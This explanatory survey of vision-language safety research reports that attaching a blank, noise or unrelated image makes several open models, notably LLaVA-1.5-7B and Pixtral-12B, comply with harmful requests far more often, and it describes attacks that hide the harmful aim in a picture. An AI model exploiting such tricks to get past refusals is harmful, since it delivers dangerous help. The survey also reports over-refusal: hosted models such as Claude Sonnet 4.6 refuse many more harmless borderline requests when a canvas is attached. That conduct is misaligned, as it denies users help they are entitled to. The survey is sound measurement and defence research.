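# Blank, noise and irrelevant image controls in vision-language safety tests

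## What is a blank, noise or unrelated image control, and what is it meant to show?

Vision-language models are language models that also accept images. To test their safety, researchers send them harmful requests, often with a picture, and record whether they refuse. A control image in these tests is a blank square, random noise or an unrelated photograph, which contains no information about the request. Researchers use it to find out whether the mere presence of a picture changes how readily a model refuses.

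Suppose a tester sends a model a request for instructions on breaking into another person's phone. The tester sends the same request four times, each in a fresh conversation: alone, with a white square, with a square of random dots, and with a photograph of a bowl of fruit. The pictures have nothing to do with phones, so if the model's response depended only on the request, it would treat all four versions alike, apart from the randomness in how it generates text. In practice, some models that refuse the request alone will answer it when the white square is attached, while others refuse more often with the square than without it.

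### How a picture reaches the language model

Most of the models in this research have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, and later experiments often tested its successor, LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions. It turns a picture into a grid of vectors, each roughly a summary of one patch. The connector is a matrix that converts each vector to the same length as the language model's word vectors. The result is a sequence of image tokens, H = W·g(X), where X is the picture, g is the encoder and W is the matrix. The language model that receives these tokens, Vicuna in LLaVA's case, is called the language backbone. In this field, the term usually means the model with its original weights, before any training on images.

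From there, the language model processes the image tokens together with the text. *From Pixels to Prompts* describes them as a prefix to the typed instruction, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising a newer model named Qwen2.5-VL, says they enter the language model's context just as word vectors do. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) write this arrangement as y = M([W·E(i), t]), where i is the picture, t the typed text, E the encoder, W the connector, M the language model and y the answer.

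Newer models keep the three parts but make them more complex. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network. Qwen3-VL, described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one image token. It also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model.

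A blank picture is processed like any other. *The Uncontrolled Variable*, a September 2026 preprint by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL turns a white canvas of 512 by 512 pixels into 256 image tokens. The language model therefore receives 256 vectors that are absent when the request is sent without an image.

The language model backbone has often learned to refuse before it is trained on images. Developers train it on human preferences until it turns down harmful text. As Li and colleagues point out, the vision-language model built on it inherits this refusal for text, while the image side stays less guarded. Training on images comes later and has other aims. Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the connector, on about 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then updated both the connector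 and the language model's weights on 158,000 examples in three categories, none intended to teach refusal: 58,000 of conversation about pictures, 23,000 of detailed description and 77,000 of reasoning about a scene.

This history does not fit every model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models adapted from a text-only language model and four released as natively multimodal. A natively multimodal model may have no text-only original. Developers may also have trained newer models to refuse harmful requests when an image is present. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, from outside a model, they cannot rule out that its training linked even a white canvas to some safety policy.

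### Three kinds of control image

A blank image is a single uniform colour, usually white. Li and colleagues used one of 500 by 500 pixels in their 2024 experiments. Zhang and colleagues attached the same file to every request in a condition, and checked before each run that there was only one file. A file that never varies cannot carry information that distinguishes one request from another. So if a model refuses a question on its own but answers it with the blank image attached, the image cannot have changed the response by supplying information about that question.

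A noise image consists of pixels with random values, typically from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Papers also use "noise" for a picture with noise added, which is not a control if part of the picture is still visible. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied noise to pictures that illustrate harmful requests, at strengths of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Only the 100 per cent setting is pure noise. The weaker settings leave some of the harmful picture visible, so they are diluted versions of the test image. The "noise" condition in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) also adds noise to an existing photograph, in an attempt to destroy its meaning. How much meaning remains depends on the amount of noise, so the image may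 have more content than a reader would assume from the label.

An unrelated image shows something recognisable that has nothing to do with the request. Zhang and colleagues used a clip-art line drawing with no writing in it. They added it because a model shown a white canvas might be reacting to the oddness of a blank attachment rather than to the presence of a picture.

A harmless photograph can still be related to the request it accompanies. For one of their two test sets, Liu and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a *related* photograph from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. A photograph of a phone on a table is harmless, but next to a request about breaking into phones it adds context that a bowl of fruit does not. Any change it causes in the model's response could therefore come partly from what it shows. The harmless COCO photographs in the 2026 study by Li and colleagues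 are labelled "safe", which describes only the picture and doesn't specify whether it is related to the request.

### The conditions and the two differences between them

A full experiment needs at least three conditions with identically worded requests: text only, a control image and a test image. The test image is the one whose effect the researchers want to study, such as a picture of the harmful act. Li and colleagues (2024) ran these three conditions, with a blank square as the control, and added a fourth in which they gave the requests directly to the language backbone.

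The text-only condition means the same vision-language model with no image attached. Some papers use the phrase more loosely. Liu and colleagues treat text-only input as a test of the language backbone, which is accurate only if training on images left the backbone's weights unchanged. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each image with a caption, so the prompt still contains a description of the image. Both are reasonable things to measure, but neither is quite the same as removing the image from the request.

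Two measures recur. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Li and colleagues define it over N requests as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ 1{J(yᵢ) = True},

where yᵢ is the model's answer to request i, J is a second model acting as judge, and the bracketed term counts 1 when the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues report a similar figure under the name "unsafe rate". The two measures need not add up to 100 per cent, because a model can give a vague or useless answer that neither refuses nor helps.

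Here is an invented set of results for one model:

| Condition | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 10% | 88% |
| White square (control image) | 30% | 67% |
| Picture of the harmful act (test image) | 45% | 50% |

The attachment effect is the control-image rate minus the text-only rate, which for attack success is 30 − 10, or +20 percentage points. The content effect is the test-image rate minus the control-image rate, which is 45 − 30, or +15 points. The same subtractions on refusal rates give −21 and −17 points, so a paper that reports refusals and one that reports attack success will describe the same weakening with opposite signs.

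The main argument for including the control is that testers can misjudge the effect of the harmful picture without it. A tester who compares only the first and last conditions sees a rise of 35 points and will probably attribute all of it to the harmful picture, although a white square accounts for 20 of them in this example. The direct comparison may also show almost no change, hiding both effects, if attaching any image makes a model more cautious while the harmful picture makes it less cautious.

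The same calculation works for harmless requests, where the unwanted outcome is a refusal, known as benign refusal. These requests often merely sound sensitive, such as an ordinary question about privacy. Zhang and colleagues measure benign refusal with and without the canvas, which gives the attachment effect on benign refusal as well as on harm.

Larger designs combine several types of image with several types of text. In the 2026 study, Li and colleagues combined each of 472 harmful aims with eight image conditions and three types of query, giving about 11,300 inputs per model. The image conditions were no image, a blank, Gaussian noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture and three styles of picture containing text. The queries were a direct harmful prompt, an unrelated safe question and a neutral request to explain the activity shown. Because the blank, noise and photograph controls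 were tested with the same aims and queries, a reader can compute the attachment effect separately for each control and see whether the choice of control matters.

### Why the request must state its harm in the text

All of these subtractions assume an explicitly harmful request, meaning that the text alone states the harmful aim. Many attacks on vision-language models instead make the request implicitly harmful by moving the harmful part from the text to the picture. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request to demonstrate hacking into personal devices. In the rewritten text, "this activity" replaces the description of hacking, and a picture of hacking shows which activity is meant.

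If a tester replaces that picture with a white square, "this activity" refers to nothing, so even a model with no safety training could give the harmful answer only by a lucky guess. Its attack success rate would be close to zero, but that rate would not measure refusal. The text-only condition fails for the same reason. A tester could instead use the original, explicit wording for the text-only condition and the rewritten wording for the picture, but then both the wording and the image change. If the model complies, the cause may be the milder text and not the image, a problem that Wei and colleagues call causal ambiguity. They add that pictures convey some harms badly. A bomb is easy to draw, but fraud or a breach of privacy is not, so the model may miss what the request is about.

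Researchers using control images therefore need requests that make sense without the picture. VLSafe, which Liu and colleagues used, has 1,110 malicious queries paired with benign pictures, and a model can answer each query without using the picture. The 750 instructions that Li and colleagues wrote for their 2024 study each contain a harmful keyword or phrase in the text. Implicit requests are still useful for studying how models respond to the content of pictures. To find the parts of a model that respond to visual harm, Li and colleagues paired thousands of harmful and harmless images with the same neutral query, so that any difference in the model's behaviour had to come from the images.

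### The two explanations at stake

When a control image does weaken refusal, there are two main explanations. One is safety forgetting, in which later training, such as training on images, changed the weights and eroded the backbone's refusal behaviour. Zou and colleagues attribute this view to the makers of VLGuard, a safety dataset for vision-language models, who also blamed harmful material in the image-training data. The other is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which a model learned to refuse and those on which it is tested. Liu and colleagues propose a version of it. Because developers train the vision and language parts separately, the model's internal representations of pictures and text occupy different regions, and attaching an image moves the whole input away from the region where the backbone learned to refuse. On the simplest reading, forgetting should already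 show when researchers compare the text-only condition with the backbone, while a shift should appear only once an image is present, as an attachment effect. This assumes that forgetting does the same damage with and without a picture, which is open to question.

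## When do such images make models comply with harmful requests?

Blank and noisy images have sharply raised the rate of harmful answers in several vision-language models. Most of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download, from 2023 and 2024. The size of the increase depends heavily on the requests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 used in most of the experiments below, a blank image raised the rate by 11 to 55 percentage points.

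### Plainly worded requests

The 55-point increase comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters and ShareGPT4V, a similar model with 7 billion. All three models came out in 2023 and use Vicuna as their language model, so the results describe an early generation. The figures are the same in the 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025.

The researchers sent the requests in five forms. The first included the dataset's own picture, the second used a blank image instead, and the third added Gaussian noise to the original picture. The fourth replaced the picture with a written caption of it, and the fifth was the request alone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model from Meta, then judged whether each answer was safe, which the researchers treated as the same as a refusal.

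On VLSafe, the set of malicious queries with benign pictures, the unsafe rates were:

| Model | Request alone | With caption | Blank image | Noise | Original picture | Attachment effect (blank) | Content effect (original − blank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91% | 5.52% | 56.87% | 57.21% | 61.53% | +54.96 | +4.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68% | 1.25% | 38.51% | 32.88% | 31.80% | +37.83 | −6.71 |
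| ShareGPT4V | 4.13% | 5.32% | 52.36% | 55.29% | 57.09% | +48.23 | +4.73 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to about 2 per cent of requests sent alone, 57 per cent of those sent with a blank image, and 61.53 per cent of those sent with the original pictures. A blank image therefore raised the rate by 55 percentage points, compared with almost 60 for the original pictures.

Noise had much the same effect as the blank image, differing by less than 6 points for every model. Parts of the photograph may still be visible under the noise, but that matters less than usual here because the photograph was harmless.

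VLSafe's pictures are harmless and its queries don't depend on them, so the original-picture condition serves roughly as a test with an unrelated photograph. The match is not exact because each query comes with its own picture, and Liu and colleagues call the pictures "auxiliary", which doesn't rule out some connection between the two.

If the content of harmless photographs weakened refusal, the original pictures should produce clearly more unsafe answers than the blank image. They produce just under 5 points more for two of the models, but almost 7 points fewer for LLaVA-1.5-13B. With independent samples of this size, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the evidence for the two increases is not very strong.

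The researchers probably scored the original pictures and the blank image on different numbers of queries. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 61.53 per cent with original pictures matches 683 of VLSafe's 1,110 queries. The 56.87 per cent with the blank image matches no whole number out of 1,110, but it does match 505 out of 888, which is exactly four-fifths of the set. The figures for LLaVA-1.5-13B have the same pattern. If the missing fifth resembles the rest, this could move the content effect by a point or so, which is trivial compared with attachment effects of 38 to 55 points.

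Captions help answer the same question, because a caption conveys much of what a photograph shows but reaches the model as ordinary text. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53 per cent of the requests with photographs and 5.52 per cent with captions. Captions leave out visual detail, but it is hard to think of a detail in a harmless photograph that would explain a 56-point gap on queries that don't depend on the photograph.

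### Jailbreak prompts

The effect is much smaller on the second test set, JailbreakLLMs. It consists of 390 jailbreak prompts (texts written to get around a model's refusals) collected from Reddit, Discord, other websites and open datasets. Liu and colleagues dropped two topics unrelated to safety, which left 330 prompts, and paired each with a related COCO photograph.

| Model | Request alone | With caption | Blank image | Noise | Original picture | Attachment effect (blank) | Content effect (original − blank) |
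|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.73% | 4.85% | 23.94% | 25.76% | 21.52% | +11.21 | −2.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.03% | 1.82% | 16.29% | 14.77% | 12.42% | +13.26 | −3.87 |
| ShareGPT4V | 10.23% | 8.33% | 23.86% | 24.24% | 19.32% | +13.63 | −4.54 |

The blank image roughly doubles the unsafe rate of the two smaller models and raises that of LLaVA-1.5-13B about fivefold. These relative increases are still large, but in percentage points they are only between a fifth and just over a third of those on VLSafe. The unsafe rates could have risen much further, since the models still answered at least three-quarters of the prompts safely with a blank image.

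One possible reason is that the wording of a jailbreak prompt already makes refusal less likely, so some requests that an image would have unlocked may already succeed as text. This can only be part of the explanation, because the text-only success rates are low too. Jailbreak prompts are also often long and elaborate, so a small model may misunderstand the request and give a muddled answer that the judge marks as safe, with or without an image. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require varying the wording while keeping the harmful aims the same.

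The original photographs produced fewer unsafe answers than the blank image in all three models, though for LLaVA-1.5-7B the difference is only eight prompts (71 against 79). The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a backbone family and were tested on the same prompts. At most, the result suggests that an ordinary photograph is no more dangerous than a blank image here, even when it relates to the request.

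Captions slightly raised every model's unsafe rate on VLSafe but lowered it on JailbreakLLMs, by almost 8 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adding harmless text can therefore also change how often models refuse, in either direction. The caption effects were all much smaller than the increases the blank image caused on VLSafe.

### The earlier observations

Liu and colleagues credit two earlier papers, both from 2024, with showing that an image without meaning, such as a blank one, can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One is by Li and colleagues, who introduced an attack called HADES. Later researchers have reused the paper's 750 requests under the same name.

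To build the requests, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 produce 50 harmful keywords in each of five categories and write three instructions around each keyword. They searched Google for a picture matching the keyword, which gave them a harmful test image to compare with the blank square. Beaver-dam-7B, a model trained on human judgements of harmful text, decided which answers were harmful. The attack success rates were:

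| Model | Text-only | Blank image | Harmful picture | Attachment effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.13% | 54.13% | 68.13% | +28.00 | +14.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA version | 26.67% | 51.73% | 62.80% | +25.06 | +11.07 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.67% | 34.00% | 43.87% | +25.33 | +9.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.80% | 8.80% | 23.47% | +6.00 | +14.67 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.00% | 23.33% | 30.67% | +23.33 | +7.34 |
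| GPT-4V | 4.80% | 3.87% | 7.20% | −0.93 | +3.33 |

(LoRA is a training method that adjusts a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.)

The attachment effects in this table differ from the changes printed in the paper because Li and colleagues compare every condition with the language backbone. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with a blank image, they report an increase of 25.20 points from Vicuna's 28.93 per cent. Without an image, LLaVA was slightly safer than Vicuna, at 26.13 per cent, so attaching the image raised its rate by 28 points. The choice of baseline matters more for Gemini Pro Vision, where the published change is +15.83 points and the attachment effect is +23.33.

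A blank image raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 23 points in four of the six models. The rate rose by 6 points in MiniGPT-4 and barely changed in GPT-4V, an early sign that the effect does not occur in every model. Some later models refuse more often when an image is attached.

The increase also varied with the type of harm. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it was largest for privacy violations, from 28 to 68 per cent, and smallest for animal abuse, from 22 to 38 per cent. Each category has 150 requests, so the difference between a 40-point and a 16-point rise is unlikely to be chance. With a blank image, Gemini Pro Vision's rate was 42.67 per cent on financial crime and 5.33 per cent on self-harm.

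Gemini's text-only result deserves some caution. Without an image, Gemini Pro Vision gave no harmful answers to the 750 requests, while Gemini Pro, the text-only model that Li and colleagues treat as its backbone, gave them to 7.5 per cent. Gemini Pro Vision may be better at refusing, but it is a hosted service, so a filter or some other rule could also have stopped requests that arrived without an image. Outside researchers can't tell which from the answers alone. The open models don't have this problem, and three of the four show an effect of similar size.

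Harmful pictures raised the rate further in all six models, by 3 to 15 points over the blank square. Liu and colleagues' harmless photographs, by contrast, had no consistent effect beyond that of a blank. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is loose. Together, they suggest that attaching any picture weakened refusal in these early models, and that the picture's content weakened it further mainly when it was harmful.

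The other 2024 paper, *Eyes Closed, Safety On* by Gou, Chen and colleagues, proposes a defence named ECSO, which relies on the difference between pictures and text. The model checks its own answer. If it classifies the answer as unsafe, it writes a caption of the picture and answers again using the caption instead of the picture.

Wei and colleagues later tested this defence on LLaVA-1.5-7B, leaving out the first check so that captions always replaced pictures. They used requests from HADES with related computer-generated images. Attack success fell from 77.3 to 30.0 per cent. Li and colleagues had measured 26.13 per cent for the same requests with no image, although with a different judge. Replacing the pictures with captions thus brought the model most of the way back to its text-only behaviour. This result is harder to interpret than the caption test on VLSafe, because these pictures were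 related to the harm and a caption might omit the detail that made them effective.

### Repeats in 2026

Wei and colleagues (2026) also report that appending a blank image to the HADES requests raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate by 28.13 per cent, evidently meaning percentage points. They mention the figure in the introduction, without the rates before and after.

This increase is very close to the 28.00 points in the 2024 study. On 750 requests, the two increases equal 211 and 210 additional harmful answers. A match this close would be surprising if a different judge had scored a fresh set of answers, since judges often disagree on borderline cases. The figure is consistent with the earlier finding but adds little independent support without the underlying rates.

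Zhang and colleagues reported a more clearly independent repeat in a September 2026 preprint, which is mostly about models that become more cautious. They chose LLaVA-1.5-7B because Wei and colleagues' result predicted that it would become less cautious. They sent it 100 harmful requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark with matched sets of harmful and harmless-but-sensitive requests, each with and without the same white canvas. They ran the model on their own servers with no moderation filter, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers using criteria from HarmBench, another safety benchmark.

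Attack success rose from 37 to 76 per cent. The researchers tested each request in both conditions. Thirty-nine requests went from no harmful answer to a harmful one, and none went the other way. If the canvas had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of all 39 going the same way would be 3.6 × 10⁻¹² (the p-value).

LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore has blank-image results on four sets of requests, from three research groups using three different judges:

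| Requests | Study | Text-only | Blank image | Attachment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | Liu and colleagues | 1.91% | 56.87% | +54.96 |
| JailbreakLLMs | Liu and colleagues | 12.73% | 23.94% | +11.21 |
| HADES | Li and colleagues | 26.13% | 54.13% | +28.00 |
| OR-Bench, harmful set | Zhang and colleagues | 37% | 76% | +39 |

The effect has the same direction in every row, so it is very unlikely to come from a single judge or a strange set of requests. Its size is much less certain, because each row combines different requests with a different experimental setup, and the text-only rates alone range from 2 to 37 per cent. It would be a mistake to quote any one row as the general effect of a blank image on this model.

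Zhang and colleagues describe LLaVA-1.5-7B as weakly aligned, meaning that it was not trained very thoroughly to refuse. The 37 per cent in the last row supports that description. On VLSafe, however, the same model refused nearly every request in text but gave unsafe answers to more than half of them when they came with a blank image. Refusing well in a text-only test therefore did not guarantee that the model would refuse well with an image.

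The preprint also tests a newer model, Pixtral-12B, which Mistral released in September 2024. Adding the canvas raised its attack success rate from 48 to 81 per cent, an increase of 33 points (95 per cent confidence interval about 22 to 43). Responses to 37 requests became harmful, while responses to 4 stopped being harmful. Zhang and colleagues label the experiment exploratory, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that the weakness extended beyond the LLaVA family and beyond 2023.

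The image seems to change how a model answers as well as whether it refuses. Zhang and colleagues describe a phishing request for which the text-only answer opens with a warning that the activity is illegal and unethical, then complies. With the blank canvas, the answer begins directly with "Here is a detailed guide:". They interpret this to mean that the canvas removes the warning without changing what the model knows. Wei and colleagues found that many harmful answers to requests with pictures did contain warnings, so a model can evidently give a harmful answer without dropping the warning. However, most of their pictures were related to the requests, and a blank canvas may affect the wording differently.

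### Related pictures and newer models

Zhang and colleagues didn't test natural photographs. They used their second control image, the line drawing, to test refusal of harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether an unrelated picture would raise LLaVA's or Pixtral's attack success as much as a white canvas does. Results with VLSafe's benign photographs suggest that an unrelated picture would do so for LLaVA.

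Wei and colleagues varied how closely the picture fits the request, using HADES, which provides five generated pictures for each harmful request. They used CLIP to rank the five by how well they matched the request, then grouped all the best matches together, all the second-best matches together, and so on, so that every group contained the same requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers more often as the match improved. This trend shows that relevance adds to the effect, although even the worst matches were not truly unrelated, because every picture was made for the request it accompanies.

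In their noise experiment, attack success also rose as the researchers reduced the noise over the harmful pictures, and it was lowest with pure noise. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who found higher rates for harmful pictures than for blank ones. It is a reason to keep the increase from blank images separate from the higher success rates of attacks with purpose-made pictures.

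Those larger numbers have fallen considerably in newer models. Wei and colleagues kept the harmful request in the text and attached a picture that combined a generated image with the harmful keyword in writing. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 84.9 per cent of the HADES requests. The rates for three successive Alibaba models were 14.9 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Without text-only rates for the same requests, these figures don't give an attachment effect. But even pictures chosen to encourage harmful answers can't have raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate by more than 2.4 percentage points.

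A blank image may make even Qwen3-VL-8B more likely to comply with harmful requests, depending on the wording. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in four ways to get past the model's usual refusals, then tested each version with and without a white canvas. The canvas lowered attack success for three of the versions and raised it by 10 points for the fourth. That increase narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the test needs repeating.

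## Which models refuse more, or do not change, when a blank image is attached?

A blank image makes some newer models refuse more often and leaves others almost unchanged. In the September 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, a white canvas increased refusals in three of four commercial models, but the increase was clear in only one of seven open-weight models. Most of the extra refusals were of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, so a test with only harmful requests would have missed them.

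### How the comparison worked

The four commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They are hosted by companies, so outsiders can send them requests but can't inspect their weights or any filters around them. The researchers ran the seven open-weight models on their own servers with no filter. The models that the canvas made less cautious, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Pixtral-12B, are both open-weight.

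Each condition used 100 requests. Hosted models can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, the setting that should make output repeatable, so the researchers collected answers with and without the canvas at the same time. For three models, they also shuffled requests with and without an image into one batch. The increases in refusal stayed within 4 points of the original ones, so request timing doesn't explain them.

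The neutral requests were ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. A "topic-matched" set came from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. The harmful set and the most important harmless set, the "borderline" one, came from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024).

Cui and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, to make borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are safe to answer. Mixtral wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote each one as five borderline prompts. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. In a typical borderline prompt, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

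Zhang and colleagues took their borderline prompts from the benchmark's "hard" subset, about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, so the refusal rates below apply to unusually difficult prompts rather than everyday questions about sensitive subjects. A few of the prompts may also be genuinely harmful. Cui and colleagues give an example in which about 1.8 per cent of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. The share is probably higher among prompts that several models refused, but it would have to be very large to account for the increases reported below.

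### Results for the hosted models

On harmful requests, the canvas lowered attack success in three of the four models:

| Model | Attachment effect | Attack success, no image → canvas | Answers that stopped being harmful | Answers that became harmful | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18 | 18% → 0% | 18 | 0 | 0.0000076 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5 | 6% → 1% | 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −6 | 11% → 5% | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
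| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1 | 14% → 13% | 6 | 5 | 1.00 |

Only the result for Claude is strong on its own. All five changes in GPT-4o-mini were towards safety, but that is not quite enough for statistical significance. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its response to 11 requests, split almost evenly between safer and less safe.

Benign refusal moved much further. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused, first without an image and then with the canvas:

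| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

Claude refused 63 of the 100 borderline requests with a white canvas attached and 12 without it. Refusals rose by 34 points for GPT-4o-mini and 23 points for Flash-Lite. When the researchers reran the borderline requests, no rate changed by more than 3 points. An unrelated line drawing also raised refusals in the same three models, by 31 to 52 points, so the effect doesn't depend on the image being blank.

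Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't become more cautious on borderline requests when the canvas was attached. Its refusals rose by about 10 points with the line drawing, but the increase was no longer significant in a larger repeat. Some passages of the preprint describe four hosted models as becoming more cautious, but its tables support this for only three.

The first borderline sample covered only deception and harassment because the researchers took the first 100 prompts from a file sorted by topic, a flaw they acknowledge. A second test, which left out Gemini 2.5 Flash, used 30 prompts from each of OR-Bench's ten topics. Across these 300 prompts, refusal rates rose by 52.3 percentage points in Claude, 36.3 in GPT-4o-mini and 34.7 in Flash-Lite. Refusals increased in all 30 combinations of model and topic, and 26 of the increases remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

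The most affected topic differed by model. Claude's refusals rose by 80 points on deception, from 6.7 to 86.7 per cent, but by only 20 points on unethical conduct. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose most on harmful advice (53 points), and Flash-Lite's rose most on sexual topics (57 points). Flash-Lite's refusals rose least on deception, by 13 points, which helps explain why the first sample understated its overall increase. These figures are imprecise because each topic had only 30 prompts, but a gap like that between Claude's 80 and 20 points is too large to dismiss.

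### Why this looks like a moved threshold

We can picture a model as scoring how risky a request seems and refusing when the score passes a threshold. If attaching an image lowers the threshold, the model will also refuse requests that scored just below the old one, but it will still answer ordinary instructions, which score much lower. This matches the results for Claude and GPT-4o-mini, which refused no more neutral requests with the canvas than without it. A model that had become more likely to refuse any request would have refused more of those too.

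A shift in threshold explains Flash-Lite's results less neatly. Its refusals of neutral requests rose from 1 to 14 per cent, although its increase on the first borderline sample was less than half of Claude's. It may have become more likely to refuse requests in general, in addition to the shift in threshold. Or its scores for neutral and borderline requests may be closer together.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates a moved threshold from a better ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) apply it to refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They call refusing a harmful request a hit and refusing a safe one a false alarm. If H and F are the rates of each, then

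d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The formulas also show why harmful requests alone can't settle the matter. H rises if the model gets better at recognising harm, but it also rises if the model refuses more of everything, and only F distinguishes the two cases. Neither paper applies these measures to images, but the figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough calculation. It uses their first borderline sample for F and counts every harmful request that got no harmful answer as a hit, with the usual small correction for rates of 0 or 100 per cent:

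| Model | d′, no image | d′, canvas | c, no image | c, canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.06 | 2.25 | 0.13 | −1.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.68 | 2.27 | −0.18 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.41 | 2.01 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 2.22 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

The changes in d′ are small and go in both directions, and with 100 requests per cell they could easily be chance. The changes in c are large for the three models that refused more. These figures suggest that the canvas made those models more likely to refuse without making them better at recognising harm. The calculation can't show whether the threshold moved or every sensitive request started to look riskier, because both would produce the same answers.

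Other additions to a prompt have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The average c was 0.30 for prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and every model differed in the same direction. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. The trade-off also appears between models. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that rejected more harmful prompts generally rejected more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

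### Results for the open-weight models

The open-weight models varied more than the hosted ones. The table again shows rates without an image, then with the canvas:

| Model | Borderline requests refused | Attack success on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4% → 13% | not reported |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% → 80% | 2% → 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
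| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

Among the borderline results, only the increase for Qwen3-VL-8B remains significant after correction for multiple tests. It is as large as the increases in the hosted models, and it occurred on a server with no moderation filter. The effect therefore does not require a company's filter, although filters may still contribute to the results for hosted models.

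Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-8B further because it stood out in a scan of five models. Its refusal rate rose by 32, 28 and 29 points in three separate collections, which suggests the increase was not just an exaggeration from picking the largest of several results. Like Claude's, its refusal rate on neutral requests barely changed, going from 2 to 5 per cent.

The canvas made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 29 more harmless requests in every hundred, but it barely changed the number of harmful answers, which went from 2 in 100 harmful requests without an image to 1 with the canvas. A tester who had only the results for harmful requests would conclude that the canvas had no effect on the model.

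Attack success started higher on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, which left the model more room to improve. With plain wording, the canvas lowered attack success from 17 to 7 per cent. In the ten answers that changed, the model without the canvas had refused in the first sentence and then given the harmful content anyway, but with the canvas it kept to the refusal. At least in these cases, the canvas seems to have made the model follow through on a refusal it was already starting, which is a narrower change than a shift in its threshold for refusing.

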